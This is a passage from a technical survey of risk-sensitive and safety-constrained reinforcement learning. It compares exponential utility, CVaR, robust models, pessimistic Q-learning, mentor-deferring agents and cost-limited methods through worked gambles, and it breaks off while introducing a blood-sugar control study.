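V(s) = max over a of min over Q of { Σ Q(s′) [ r + V(s′) ] + (1/θ) D(Q‖P(· | s, a)) }

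and solving the inner minimum leads back to the exponential criterion's own recursion. (Osogami's printed formulas multiply the relative entropy by the risk-aversion parameter instead of dividing by it. Noorani and colleagues give the identity correctly.) For an engineer who wants this kind of robustness, the practical benefit is that the adversary disappears from the calculation.

The identity also implies that if a policy has certainty equivalent c and the true distribution of runs is Q, its true expected return is at least c − D(Q‖P)/θ. Noorani and colleagues use this bound to limit the probability of a low return. The bound is often loose. For example, at θ = 0.05, if the true probability of B's loss is 0.01, the bound is 6.97, while the true mean is 9.

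It also does not cover their own test, which changed the length of a pole that an agent was balancing. In the standard version of that task, the pole's position, its speed and the agent's push exactly determine how the pole moves. A different length produces movements that the original model rules out, so the relative entropy is infinite. The agents coped better with the new lengths, but the identity alone cannot explain why.

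### Limits in place of a penalty

Conditional value-at-risk has a similar reading, with a hard limit instead of a penalty. It is the lowest expected return under any Q that satisfies

Q(x) ≤ P(x) / α for every outcome x

With α = 0.01, the adversary can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 100. It raises the probability of option B's loss from 0.1 to 10 per cent, which gives B a mean of 0, the same as its CVaR.

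For entropic value-at-risk, the adversary has a fixed allowance of relative entropy:

D(Q‖P) ≤ log(1/α)

This follows from the formula in terms of θ. If we write the exponential criterion in that formula as a minimum over Q, 1/θ becomes the Lagrange multiplier that enforces the limit.

| Criterion | What the adversary may do | Probability of B's loss | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | Nothing | 0.1% | 9.90 |
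| Exponential, θ = 0.05 | Anything, for a penalty of 20 per unit of relative entropy | 12.9% | 7.25 |
| CVaR, α = 0.01 | Multiply probabilities by up to 100 | 10% | 0 |
| Entropic value-at-risk, α = 0.01 | Use up to 4.6 units of relative entropy | 75% | −64.8 |
| Minimax | Choose any possible outcome | 100% | −90 |

The exponential agent uses a higher probability of the loss than the CVaR agent does, but it values B more because the penalty adds to B's value.

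The table also shows why entropic value-at-risk is such a poor approximation to CVaR when losses are rare. If no probability rises by more than a factor of 1/α, the logarithm of Q/P never exceeds log(1/α), and neither does its average, the relative entropy. The entropic adversary can therefore choose every model available to the CVaR adversary at the same α, and many others. Raising the probability of B's loss from 0.1 to 10 per cent uses only 0.37 of the 4.6 units of relative entropy allowed, so the entropic adversary can raise it much further.

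In tasks with many steps, static and nested CVaR correspond to different limits on modelling error. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, interpret static CVaR as the expected cost under the worst modelling errors, with a limit on total error over the whole run. Osogami proved that nested CVaR is equivalent to a robust problem in which each transition probability can rise by a factor of up to 1/α at every step.

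In the version of option B with three safeguards, each safeguard fails with probability 0.1, and the loss occurs only if all three fail. At α = 0.1, the static adversary can make the whole accident ten times as likely, which raises its probability to 0.01 and gives B a value of 9. The nested adversary can make each failure ten times as likely, so all three become certain and B's value falls to −90. The nested value may not be absurd for a designer who fears that one fault in the model, such as an overlooked common power supply, affects all the safeguards.

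Osogami also considered weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels, partly because the adversary gives good outcomes zero probability when α is small. Giving equal weight to the mean and to CVaR at α = 0.01 raises the probability of B's loss to about 5 per cent and gives B a value of 4.95. The adversary must then leave every outcome with at least half its nominal probability, so large gains still affect the value.

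None of the adversaries in the table can introduce an outcome that the nominal model rules out. If a designer builds a model in which a bridge cannot collapse, raising θ or lowering α will not make the agent more careful on the bridge.

### Dislike of chance and doubt about the model

An agent that dislikes known risks can follow the same policy as one that doubts its model, but the two should respond differently to new data. Suppose option B has been run a hundred times without a loss. If the true probability of a loss were 12.9 per cent, the chance of this happening would be about one in a million, so 12.9 per cent is no longer a credible estimate of how wrong the model might be. But θ = 0.05 can still be as reasonable as before if it expresses how much someone dislikes a loss of 90.

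An agent that takes B only when it is 95 per cent confident that the probability of the loss is below 0.01 will refuse B at first and accept it after about 300 runs without a loss. An agent with θ = 0.05 that knows the probability is exactly 0.001 will always refuse B. A designer should therefore lower θ as data accumulates if the exponential criterion is an allowance for model error, but not if it is used because bad luck would do serious harm. The same distinction applies to α in CVaR.

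Independent bad luck also averages out over a thousand runs, whereas a wrong probability affects every run in the same direction. If the true probability of the loss is 0.02, a thousand runs of B have an expected total of 8,000, compared with 9,000 for A. Under the exponential criterion, an agent that refuses one run of B also refuses a thousand. This is hard to justify if the agent is only worried about bad luck, but it makes more sense if the agent suspects that the model is wrong.

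### Learning a robust policy from samples

Ordinary Q-learning uses next states from the agent's environment, so its estimates approach the values under that environment's model. A robust agent needs next states from the worst model in the set, but it normally doesn't observe them.

In *Robust Q-Learning for Finite Ambiguity Sets*, Decker and Sester (2024) assume the designer can write down a finite list of models for each state and action. At every step, the agent uses its current estimates to find the model on the list with the lowest expected value, draws the next state from that model, and makes an ordinary Q-learning update. They prove that the estimates converge to the robust values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate falls at a suitable pace. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of models.

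Their method suits a designer who has specific errors in mind. In one of their test problems, an agent sees how many of ten coins came up heads and can bet 1 on whether the next throw will have more heads or fewer. A tie loses the bet. If the coins are fair, the best policy bets after every total except 5. If the designer lists only two models, one with fair coins and one with coins that come up heads 60 per cent of the time, the best robust policy also doesn't bet after a total of 6. With fair coins, it still bets on 55 per cent of throws.

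Most earlier methods used a ball, the set of all models within some distance of a reference model. Decker and Sester compare their list with the smallest ball around the fair coins that includes the 60 per cent coins, measuring distance by how far the totals must shift on average. This ball also contains many distributions that no set of ten identical coins could produce. The best policy for it bets only after totals of 0, 1, 9 or 10, which occur in about 2 per cent of throws with fair coins. Guarding against implausible models can thus make an agent miss nearly all its opportunities.

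*Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiao and Li, 2025) uses a ball of models around the nominal environment but needs only one continuous stream of experience from that environment. The adversary can move up to a share σ of the probability from some next states to others. In the rare-loss example, moving 0.009 is enough to make the agent indifferent between A and B. If the loss were rarer in the nominal environment, the adversary would have to move slightly more, but never more than 0.01.

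Against an agent with known values, such an adversary takes probability away from the best next states. Jiao and Li imitate this by editing the agent's experience. If the agent reaches a state whose estimated value is above a threshold, it updates as if it had reached a fixed state instead. It uses estimates from an earlier stage of learning to decide which states to replace. The agent stores only a table of action values, whereas methods that estimate the whole transition model need memory for every combination of state, action and next state.

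For a small permitted error ε, the number of steps the agent needs is of the order of

1 / [ μ_min ε² (1 − γ)³ max(1 − γ, σ) ]

apart from logarithmic factors, where μ_min is the share of steps that the agent spends on its least-visited pair of state and action. This is never more than the corresponding bound for ordinary Q-learning. With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, it is ten times smaller. A likely reason is that the adversary keeps sending the agent to the same bad state, so the consequences of any one action fade sooner.

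An earlier bound, which Yang and colleagues published in 2023 for a different type of ball, grows as 1/μ_min⁹. If the rarest pair makes up 1 per cent of the agent's steps, that factor is 10¹⁸, compared with 100 in Jiao and Li's bound. Both bounds grow without limit as μ_min approaches 0, so an agent that seldom tries a dangerous action still learns its value slowly, and one that never tries it has no guarantee.

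### An agent that can ask for help

Robust methods like these need a reasonable model of every state, including the ones the agent should avoid. Cohen and Hutter (2020) object in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that obtaining such a model requires seeing each kind of failure first. They designed an idealised agent for environments that may never repeat a state.

The agent starts with a very large collection of possible world-models, gives each a prior probability, and updates these probabilities as it gains experience. At each step it takes the most probable models until together they cover a chosen share of its belief, such as 95 per cent. It then plans to maximise its expected return under the worst of them. (Cohen and Hutter call this share β, but it has nothing to do with Gaskett's β.)

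An agent this pessimistic would rarely try anything new, so it also has a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. Before acting, the agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs. It lets the mentor choose the action if the modeled mentor's value in that world exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is 0, the lowest possible. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to 0.

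Their main safety result covers a broad class of events that have never happened before. For any such event E, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. The designer does not have to describe E or even think of it. The proof uses a world-model that matches the true one until E happens and gives a reward of 0 forever afterwards. Until E happens, both models fit the agent's experience equally well. If the agent's set of models is large enough to include this one, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of 0, and the agent either chooses something else or asks the mentor.

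The required pessimism can be extreme. The probability that the guarantee fails is at most (1 − β) divided by the prior probability of the world-model used in the proof. If that prior is one in a billion, a 99 per cent guarantee requires the agent's set of models to cover all but one part in 100 billion of its belief. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor act for a long period first would raise the probability of the relevant models. The agent can be computed only with very simple collections of models.

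The guarantee applies to good and bad novelties alike, so the agent will also avoid harmless actions that nobody has tried, until the mentor tries them. It covers only events that the agent's action determines. If a robot takes a familiar route and crashes by chance, the crash enters its history before its next action. Every action then has a worst-case value of 0, so the robot hands control to the mentor, and under the theorem, the crash does not count as the agent's doing. Like other robust agents, the agent takes expectations within each model, and it can accept a small risk of disaster if it is confident that the risk is small.

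## What the criteria share and where they differ

Of the four early proposals, minimax and exponential utility belong together, in a group that also includes conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) and robust models. The α-value belongs to this group only when α = 0, and β-pessimistic Q-learning guards against a different kind of danger. This grouping nearly reverses that of García and Fernández, who put minimax with the α-value and β-pessimistic Q-learning and gave exponential utility a separate heading.

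In finance, "coherent" describes a single criterion that satisfies four axioms about how to value gambles, not a group of criteria that belong together. Minimax and CVaR satisfy the axioms, but the α-value and exponential utility do not, so the axioms separate exponential utility from its closest relatives. They hardly apply to β-pessimistic Q-learning, which values any gamble at its mean when no decisions follow it.

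### Where each parameter starts and ends

| Criterion | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | θ near 0: the mean | Very large θ: the worst possible return |
| CVaR | α = 1: the mean | α near 0: the worst possible return |
| α-value | α = 0: the worst possible return | α near 1: the best possible return |
| β-pessimistic Q-learning | β = 0: the mean | β = 1: the mean if every later action is the worst available |

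Minimax has no parameter, but each of the first three criteria becomes minimax at one extreme of its own parameter. β-pessimistic Q-learning does not, because it averages over random outcomes even at β = 1.

For some options, no setting of α makes the α-value equal the mean. Option B's α-value jumps from −90 to 10 when α reaches 0.001, while its mean is 9.90. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz describe a lottery that pays 1,000 with probability 0.05 and nothing otherwise, and note that most people would rather have a sure 50, the lottery's mean. The lottery's α-value is 0 for any α below 0.95 and 1,000 from there on, so an agent with α at 0.96 would choose the lottery over a sure 999.

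Two criteria can share both end points and still lead to different choices in between. In Coraluppi and Marcus's three-action problem, the exponential criterion selects action 2 over a more than forty-fold range of θ. CVaR never selects action 2, because it switches directly from action 1 to action 3 when α falls below about 0.98.

A parameter's value also makes it hard to tell how close the agent is to being risk-neutral or worst-case. *Risk-sensitive safety specifications for stochastic systems using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2019) compares CVaR with an exponential criterion on a stormwater system and a thermal system. It treats an α of 0.99 and a risk aversion of 0.01 as risk-neutral, and an α of 0.01 and a risk aversion of 0.99 as worst-case. These labels would not fit option B. Its CVaR at α = 0.01 is 0, far above the worst return of −90. Its certainty equivalent at θ = 0.99 is −83,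 which is close to the worst case. If the designer measured the same payoffs in hundreds, however, the certainty equivalent would be 0.098, close to the mean of 0.099.

### A rarer and larger loss

Option C pays 10, except that with probability 0.0001 it pays −990. Compared with B, the accident is ten times rarer and lowers the payout by ten times as much. The mean is 9.90 for both, so a risk-neutral agent is indifferent between them. The table shows when an agent prefers option A, which always pays 9.

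| Criterion | Prefers A to B | Prefers A to C |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | Never | Never |
| Minimax | Always | Always |
| Exponential | θ above 0.036 | θ above 0.0036 |
| α-value | α below 0.001 | α below 0.0001 |
| CVaR | α below 0.1 | α below 0.1 |
| β-pessimistic Q-learning | Never | Never |
| Entropic value-at-risk | α below 0.986 | α below 0.9986 |
| Neuneier and Mihatsch's reweighting | κ above 0.82 | κ above 0.82 |
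| Robust model | Set allows a loss probability above 0.01 | Set allows a loss probability above 0.001 |

With α = 0.01, the α-value of both gambles is 10 and the agent accepts either one. With α = 0.0005, it refuses B but accepts C, because C's loss is rare enough to ignore. Under the exponential criterion with θ = 0.01, the agent instead accepts B, which is worth 9.83, and refuses C, which is worth −106.

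These differences come from how each criterion trades probability against severity. The bad outcome in option B pays 100 less than the normal payout. If that outcome became ten times rarer, how much less than the normal payout could it pay before the gamble was worth less than it is now?

Under minimax the answer is still 100, because a possible loss counts in full however rare it is. Under expected return it is 1,000. CVaR also gives 1,000 if α is at least 0.001, because it multiplies the probability of the loss by a fixed factor of 1/α without changing its size. The exponential criterion gives 290 at θ = 0.01, 163 at θ = 0.0364 and 123 at θ = 0.1, so raising θ moves the answer from the expected-return value towards the minimax value. The α-value has no fixed trade-off between probability and size. The loss can be arbitrarily large if its new probability is below α, but it cannot grow at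 all if that probability is above α.

β-pessimistic Q-learning treats luck as expected return does, so neither B nor C worries the agent. On a ledge where the wrong action pays −990 instead of −90, the agent prefers A once β exceeds 0.001 instead of 0.01. The size of the loss matters in direct proportion, but its probability is now β, which the designer chooses.

Repeating the choice can reverse these decisions. An agent that applies the α-value with α = 0.0005 to its total return refuses one run of B but accepts a thousand. It accepts one run of C but refuses a thousand, because their α-value is 8,000, which corresponds to two losses, while A would give 9,000. With static CVaR at α = 0.05, the agent refuses a single run of either B or C. It accepts a thousand runs of B but refuses a thousand runs of C, which are worth only about 8,900 because C's losses are too rare to average out over that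 many runs.

### Which criteria dynamic programming can optimise

Dynamic programming plans backwards with a Bellman equation and chooses the best action in each state separately. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, worked out which criteria it can optimise exactly in tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. Their result also covers distributional methods, which keep the whole distribution of returns for each state instead of a single value.

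They proved that any such criterion needs two properties. One is independence, which means that mixing the same third gamble into X and Y must not reverse a preference between them. The α-value lacks this property. This matters because an agent that plans backwards chooses between X and Y before it considers the runs that never reach that choice. Defourny and colleagues had similarly pointed out that the agent ranks the actions in a state without knowing how likely it is to reach that state.

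The other property, translation, requires that adding the same sure amount to X and Y not reverse the preference, because the agent also chooses without knowing what it has already earned.

CVaR also fails the independence test, which is why the agent in Gagne and Dayan's example plans to gamble in the second state but would rather stop once it gets there. A square-root utility passes the independence test but fails the translation test, because existing wealth affects the choice.

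To see which criteria pass, Marthe and colleagues start from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. It implies that any continuous criterion with the independence property ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function f. (A criterion is continuous if a small enough change in the distribution of returns changes its value only slightly.) Suppose that under f, a coin toss for 0 or h is exactly as good as a sure amount m(h). By the translation property, the two must stay equally good when someone adds any amount x to both:

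½ [ f(x) + f(x + h) ] = f(x + m(h))

Differentiating twice with respect to h and then setting h to 0 gives

f″(x) = 4m″(0) f′(x)

The only solutions are straight lines, which give expected return, and exponentials, which give risk-averse or risk-seeking exponential utility. This argument assumes that f is smooth, but Marthe later proved the result without that assumption. The theorem does not cover minimax, which is not continuous.

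Keeping the whole distribution of returns therefore does not let an agent optimise any more criteria exactly. Marthe and colleagues add that algorithms which maximise CVaR greedily in each state are not guaranteed to achieve the best CVaR, although in some experiments they learned faster or reached a higher average return.

Computing a criterion for a fixed policy is easier than optimising it. An agent can calculate the variance of the return by working backwards if it also tracks the mean, but it cannot minimise the variance this way, because the policy with the best mean may not have the best second moment. If it has the full distribution of returns, it can calculate any criterion for a fixed policy, at least approximately.

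The approximation matters greatly for rare losses. A common method stores N equally weighted quantiles, the lowest at level 1/(2N). Ávila Pires and colleagues used 128 quantiles for their agent in grid experiments, so the lowest level was about 0.004. Such a record of option B would omit its loss, which has probability 0.001, and contain only payoffs of 10. Every criterion in the table above that depends on the distribution of returns, including minimax, would then favour B. It takes more than 500 quantiles to include B's loss and more than 5,000 to include C's.

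### What is special about exponential utility

A theorem from mathematical finance also singles out exponential utility. Kupper and Schachermayer proved that a criterion must be of the exponential type if it depends only on the distribution of final payoffs, puts some weight on every possible loss, and never gives the decision-maker a reason to abandon the original plan. Their theorem assumed an infinite horizon, but *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) shows that two periods are enough.

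With CVaR, a designer has to choose between consistent plans and values that depend only on the distribution of the return. Static CVaR depends only on that distribution, but a plan that is optimal at the start may stop being optimal partway through. Nested CVaR removes that problem, but it can give different values to two options with the same distribution, as it does when option B's loss requires three safeguards to fail. These theorems don't cover β-pessimistic Q-learning either. Its agent values a ledge where the right action gives a return of 10 less than a guaranteed 10, even though both have the same distribution of returns under the best policy.

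Discounting weakens the special status of exponential utility. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) proves that the exponential criterion is time-consistent if its risk aversion θ stays constant, but discounting shrinks the effective θ at every step.

Ávila Pires and colleagues found a related limit when they added the agent's running total of rewards to the state. In a task with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, this addition removes the need for the translation property, so an agent can optimise the expected value of any utility function, including a square root. CVaR still violates independence, so the agent has to optimise it indirectly, through the expected shortfall from a target.

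In discounted tasks that never end, their method also requires preferences to stay the same when every return is multiplied by γ. Expected shortfall meets this condition because it shrinks in proportion to the returns, but exponential utility does not because its choices depend on the size of the stakes. The method therefore handles the expected-shortfall problem behind CVaR more directly than exponential utility here.

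Ávila Pires and colleagues also looked for a criterion that only distributional methods could optimise. Their candidate scores a policy 1 if its return is certain to be nonnegative and 0 otherwise, and no expected utility can reproduce this score. Marthe pointed out that a policy with the best possible worst-case return also gets the best possible score, so ordinary minimax planning already solves the problem.

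Exponential utility has a computational advantage because its risk aversion is constant, but that doesn't make it the right way to weigh rare losses. Constant risk aversion also means that an agent that rejects a gamble once must reject a thousand independent runs of it.

### One pessimism or different questions

One could still argue that all these criteria express the same pessimism to different degrees. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give good evidence for this by describing a general class that includes both the exponential criterion and CVaR. For each criterion in the class, an adversary changes the probabilities to minimize the expected return plus a penalty for the size of the change, and the criterion equals that minimum. Minimax is the limit in which the adversary can choose any possible outcome without penalty. Among the criteria that use a tail probability α, Marthe notes that the α-value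 is never below CVaR at the same α, and CVaR is never below entropic value-at-risk. For option B at α = 0.01, the three values are 10, 0 and −64.8.

But no adversary of this kind can produce the α-value. An adversary can always leave the probabilities unchanged and incur no penalty, so the resulting value can never be above the mean, whereas option B's α-value is above the mean at α = 0.01. β-pessimistic Q-learning does have an adversary, but it takes over the agent's actions and cannot change the probabilities of what follows each action.

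Exponential utility and CVaR do share a form of pessimism, but their settings do not translate into each other. Suppose a designer chooses θ = 0.0364 for one agent and a CVaR level of α = 0.1 for another, so that both are indifferent between A and B. When option C replaces B, the CVaR agent is still indifferent, while the exponential agent values C at −737. Rescaling the payoffs would also separate the two agents, since it changes only the exponential agent's choice. (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz state that every criterion in their class becomes risk-neutral as the stakes shrink, but this is not true of CVaR, which scales in exact proportion to the payoffs.)

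The opposing view is that the criteria measure different things. Smith and Chapman (2021), in *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria*, contrast exponential utility, which transforms the size of every outcome, with CVaR, which concerns a fraction of the outcomes. If half of B's runs paid a million instead of 10, B's CVaR would not change, but its certainty equivalent at θ = 0.0364 would rise from 9 to about 27, so the exponential agent would now choose B.

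This second view predicts the agents' choices better. The α-value measures reliability, CVaR measures the average of the worst runs, exponential utility measures the sure payment someone would accept instead, and β-pessimistic Q-learning accounts for losing control. The idea of a single pessimism explains why minimax, exponential utility and CVaR share so much mathematics, but agents using criteria with the same mathematics can still differ on option C.

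## Choosing a criterion for an application

Since the criteria can rank even simple gambles like options B and C differently, a designer has to start from the facts of the application. The table lists relevant facts and what each one favours.

| What is true of the application | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Accidents come from chance, at roughly known odds | CVaR, the exponential criterion or a limit on the accident's probability |
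| The model may be wrong | A robust model |
| The agent may fail to carry out the right action | β-pessimistic Q-learning |
| Nobody can estimate the accident's probability, but some policy rules the accident out | Minimax |
| A result either passes or fails | The α-value or a limit on the probability of failure |
| A loss twice as large is about twice as bad | CVaR |
| A loss twice as large is far more than twice as bad | The exponential criterion |
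| The owner can absorb every loss, and there will be many runs | Expected return |

More than one row usually applies. A delivery robot that works near a drop may slip on ice, follow a wrong map or jam a motor, and no single parameter covers all three. Accident records can show which danger dominates. The cause is chance if accidents happen about as often as the model predicts, and a wrong model if they happen much more often. If the robot did something other than what the agent chose, the cause is loss of control.

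A designer may not need to know the exact probability of the accident. Option A becomes better than option B when that probability exceeds 0.01 under expected return, or 0.01 × α under CVaR. At α = 0.1 the CVaR threshold is 0.001, so if every credible estimate is below 0.001, B is better under both criteria and more data would not change the decision.

Whether the severity of a harm matters once it passes a threshold can depend on where the agent works. Majumdar and Pavone (2017) point out in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* that limits on the probability of an event suit yes-or-no harms such as collisions. Such a limit is reasonable for a warehouse robot that never exceeds walking pace. The designer of a car needs a criterion that distinguishes a scraped bumper from a crash at full speed, since both count as collisions.

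If the agent can recover from every loss, a repair cost in the reward is often enough. If it can't, the designer can restrict it to actions it can undo. Wachi and colleagues describe a 2012 algorithm by Moldovan and Abbeel that requires the agent to be able to return to its safe starting state. Under this rule, a planetary rover would drive down a slope only if it could climb back up, though it could still be damaged along the way.

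Many robots also replan as they act. With static CVaR, such a robot has to store its remaining target to stick to its original plan. It doesn't need to store a target with expected return, the undiscounted exponential criterion or nested criteria.

The people who set the tolerance may think in different units, such as a probability per year for a regulator or an amount of money for an insurer. Neither is likely to have a view on θ, which depends on the unit of reward, or on β, which applies per step. Asking them about gambles can help the designer choose a criterion. Suppose a robot's owner would accept no less than a sure 9 in exchange for option B. Both the exponential criterion and CVaR can produce that answer, so the designer should also ask about option C, whose loss is rarer and larger. CVaR fits an owner who again says 9, while the exponential criterion fits one who would pay a large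 sum to get rid of option C.

### Axioms as a guide

Majumdar and Pavone argue that roboticists should choose risk measures by the axioms they satisfy, as financial theorists have done. They find both of the usual choices in robotics, expected cost and worst-case cost, inadequate. A passenger would not be much reassured to hear that a car does not crash on average, and a car that must never crash could not drive at all. Adjusting the costs until the robot behaves well can turn into what they call "cost function hacking".

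They imagine an agency that certifies robots. Before a robot goes into use, its owner must deposit enough money to satisfy the agency that the owner can cover the costs the robot may cause. The size of the deposit is the measure of risk, so all costs have to be in money. Majumdar and Pavone require this measure to have the four properties of a coherent risk measure and two more:

- Comonotone additivity: if two costs always rise and fall together, the deposit for both is the sum of the separate deposits.
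- Law invariance: if two robots have the same distribution of costs, they need the same deposit.

The mean, the worst case and CVaR all satisfy these axioms, so the axioms leave a wide choice. Suppose a robot causes damage of 100 with probability 0.001 and no damage otherwise. The deposit is 0.10 under the mean, 10 under CVaR at α = 0.01 and 100 under the worst case. The agency has to choose a deposit within this thousandfold range on other grounds.

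Some of the axioms are also open to dispute. Majumdar and Pavone defend positive homogeneity, which makes the deposit proportional to the costs, by saying that multiplying all costs by a constant only changes their units. Switching from dollars to cents does only change the units, but damage that is a hundred times larger may bankrupt the owner. Comonotone additivity raises the same difficulty, since two robots that crash in the same storm may ruin an owner who could have survived either crash alone. The axiom also excludes every expectile except the mean, although expectiles are the coherent criteria that an agent can learn most directly.

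A law-invariant criterion depends only on the distribution of costs, so it doesn't account for who is harmed. Two robots with the same cost distribution get the same score, even if one injures its owner and the other injures passers-by. Measuring costs in money is hardest to accept when the harm is injury or death, and without it, interpreting risk as a deposit is much less convincing.

### Limiting a separate safety cost

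A designer who doesn't want to price harm can leave it out of the return. The agent receives a reward for the task and a separate cost C for harm, and it solves

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

where d is a limit that the designer sets. The return stays risk-neutral. Wachi and colleagues compare seven formulations of this kind. Some limit the mean cost, others limit the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, and the strictest require the cost to stay within its limit with probability 1. They also mention Safe RLHF, a 2023 method for training language models that balances helpfulness against harmfulness.

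Some of these limits imply others. The probability of entering an unsafe state at least once is never higher than the expected number of steps in unsafe states, so limiting the expected number also limits the probability. Using the limit on expected steps instead makes the problem easier to solve but can be much too strict. If a robot that enters an unsafe area stays there for 50 steps on average, a limit of 0.01 on the expected number of steps allows it to enter in at most one run in 5,000.

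Geibel and Wysotzki limit the probability of reaching an error state, such as an explosion, which ends the run. They give the agent a penalty of 1 if a run ends in an error state and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the total penalty for a run is 1 or 0, and its mean is the probability of an error. The agent can therefore learn this probability, ρ(s), much as it learns the value V(s).

The designer chooses the highest acceptable probability, ω. The algorithm looks for the policy that maximises

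ξV(s) − ρ(s)

The algorithm starts with ξ = 0, which gives the safest policy it can find. If that policy's error probability already exceeds ω, the limit is probably out of reach. Otherwise the algorithm raises ξ in small steps until the probability of an error in some state goes above ω. When both quantities have the same discount factor, maximising this expression is equivalent to subtracting 1/ξ from the reward whenever the agent reaches an error state, so the algorithm is in effect searching for the penalty that the designer would otherwise have to guess.

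They tried this on a six-by-six grid with error states along two sides, where the agent slipped 21 per cent of the time and earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. The limit on risk was 0.13. The policy with the highest return had an average value of 0.46 but broke the limit in two squares. The safest policy kept to the limit wherever possible and had an average value of 0.442. The algorithm stopped between these two policies at ξ = 0.64, which corresponds to a penalty of about 1.6.

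Their larger test was a tank that feeds a distillation column. The reward depended only on how close the outflow stayed to 0.8, and an error occurred if the tank's level left its permitted range at any of 16 steps. With errors limited to 10 per cent, the squared deviations from 0.8 added up to 0.020 on average, compared with 0.048 for an earlier, mostly analytical method. Much of the improvement came from letting the controller react to the tank's level, since a version that fixed all its actions in advance averaged 0.062.

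Geibel and Wysotzki also trained Neuneier and Mihatsch's reweighted Q-learning on the tank. It learned to set the outflow to 0.8 in every state, and adjusting κ did not make the policy more cautious. This policy earns the highest possible return in every run, even if the tank overflows. It would also be acceptable under minimax, the exponential criterion, the α-value and CVaR, because its returns contain no losses.

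### Limiting the tail of the cost

A policy can satisfy a limit on its mean cost and still exceed that limit in many individual runs. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent takes two steps. At each step it can either move, which brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stay where it is. The limit on the mean total cost is 1.95. An agent that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has a mean total cost of 1.8, which is within the limit, but in 81 per cent of runs its total cost is 2, which is above it.

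Yang and colleagues limit the CVaR of the cost instead, which here is the mean of the highest α share of costs. Their method is an actor-critic algorithm, in which one neural network (the actor) chooses actions and others (the critics) estimate the consequences. Two networks estimate the mean and variance of the safety cost. If costs follow a normal distribution,

CVaR of cost = mean + k × standard deviation

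where k depends only on α and is about 1.75 for α = 0.1. During training, the weight on this quantity rises when it is above the limit and falls when it is below, so the agent keeps adjusting its own exchange rate between reward and cost.

The normal distribution describes rare accidents poorly. For a cost of 100 with probability 0.001, the true CVaR at α = 0.001 is 100, but the formula that assumes a normal distribution gives 10.7. An agent that relies on this formula could wrongly conclude that it meets a limit of 15.

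Rare events are also hard to estimate while the agent is learning. Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SteinGate*, point out that the distribution of costs shifts with every change of policy, so data about its tail soon go out of date. Their method compares recent costs with a reference distribution that the designer considers acceptable. If the difference is too large, the agent stops pursuing reward and tries only to reduce cost. On simulated control tasks, this made violations of the cost limit during training rarer and less severe. But the comparison treats all costs above the limit as equal, so it cannot distinguish a slight violation from a severe one.

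The exponential criterion reappears when the aim is to keep a machine safe for as long as possible. The probability of surviving many steps is built from products of the survival probabilities at each step, and a product is the exponential of a sum of logarithms. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) uses this to treat avoiding unsafe states as a risk-sensitive problem with two controllers. The first minimises the average cost of the task. The second maximises the long-run survival rate, assuming that the first may take the worst available action. The designer doesn't have to choose θ, because the formula follows from the definition of survival.

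Lin and colleagues say they aim to strictly prevent unsafe states, but maximising the survival rate does this only if the best achievable rate is perfect. If the logarithm of the survival probability falls by 0.001 per step, the chance of surviving 1,000 steps is about 37 per cent, and the machine will eventually enter an unsafe state.

### A limit or an exchange rate

*Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and includes harm in the objective. For a simulated robot, the objective is the expected cost of the task plus λ times the CVaR of the robot's safety violations. The robot reached its goal more often and collided less often than risk-neutral versions did, but someone still has to choose the weight λ.

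A limit is easier to justify than an exchange rate when reward and harm have no common unit, as with a plant's yield and a worker's life, or when a regulator has already set the limit. Operators can also check whether a limit is being met by counting breaches, if breaches are not too rare. An exchange rate makes more sense for harm that has a market price, such as wear on a gearbox, where any reduction is worth something and no particular amount is unacceptable.

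A limit on the probability of an accident still implies an exchange rate between reward and accidents. Suppose option A pays 9 safely, while option B always pays 10 but also has a 0.001 chance of causing an accident. If the accident's probability must not exceed 0.0005, the best policy chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. It earns 0.50 more than A on average and adds a 0.0005 chance of an accident, so it gains 1,000 per accident. If rewards are in dollars and the accident would kill someone, few designers would defend that price. The coin toss may also be hard to defend after an accident. Geibel and Wysotzki consider only policies without randomness, partly to keep the agent predictable, and under that restriction the agent has to take A.

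### Blood sugar control

People with type 1 diabetes take insulin to lower their blood sugar, but too much can lower it dangerously. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, trained a controller on simulated patients for a month and tested it for the next 14 days. Every three minutes, it chose a dose using the last 24 minutes of glucose sensor readings and doses, because it could not observe how much of a meal the patient had absorbed.

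For each possible dose, one model predicts a near-term risk score between 0 and 1, and five others estimate the dose's long-term value. The controller combines them as

(1 − risk) × highest estimate + risk × lowest estimate

and takes the best dose among those with a risk score of at most 0.25. If there are none, it takes the dose with the lowest score. The formula resembles Gaskett's, but here the highest and lowest figures are rival estimates for the same action. The pessimism therefore guards against errors in the estimates, not against the agent's later mistakes. Otherwise, the controller maximises expected return with a penalty for predicted risk.

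The table shows the percentage of time that patients spent with blood sugar in the target range, below 70 mg/dL, and above 180 mg/dL. PID is a standard feedback controller, PPO is a common reinforcement learning method, and the belief planner tracks the probabilities of hidden states.

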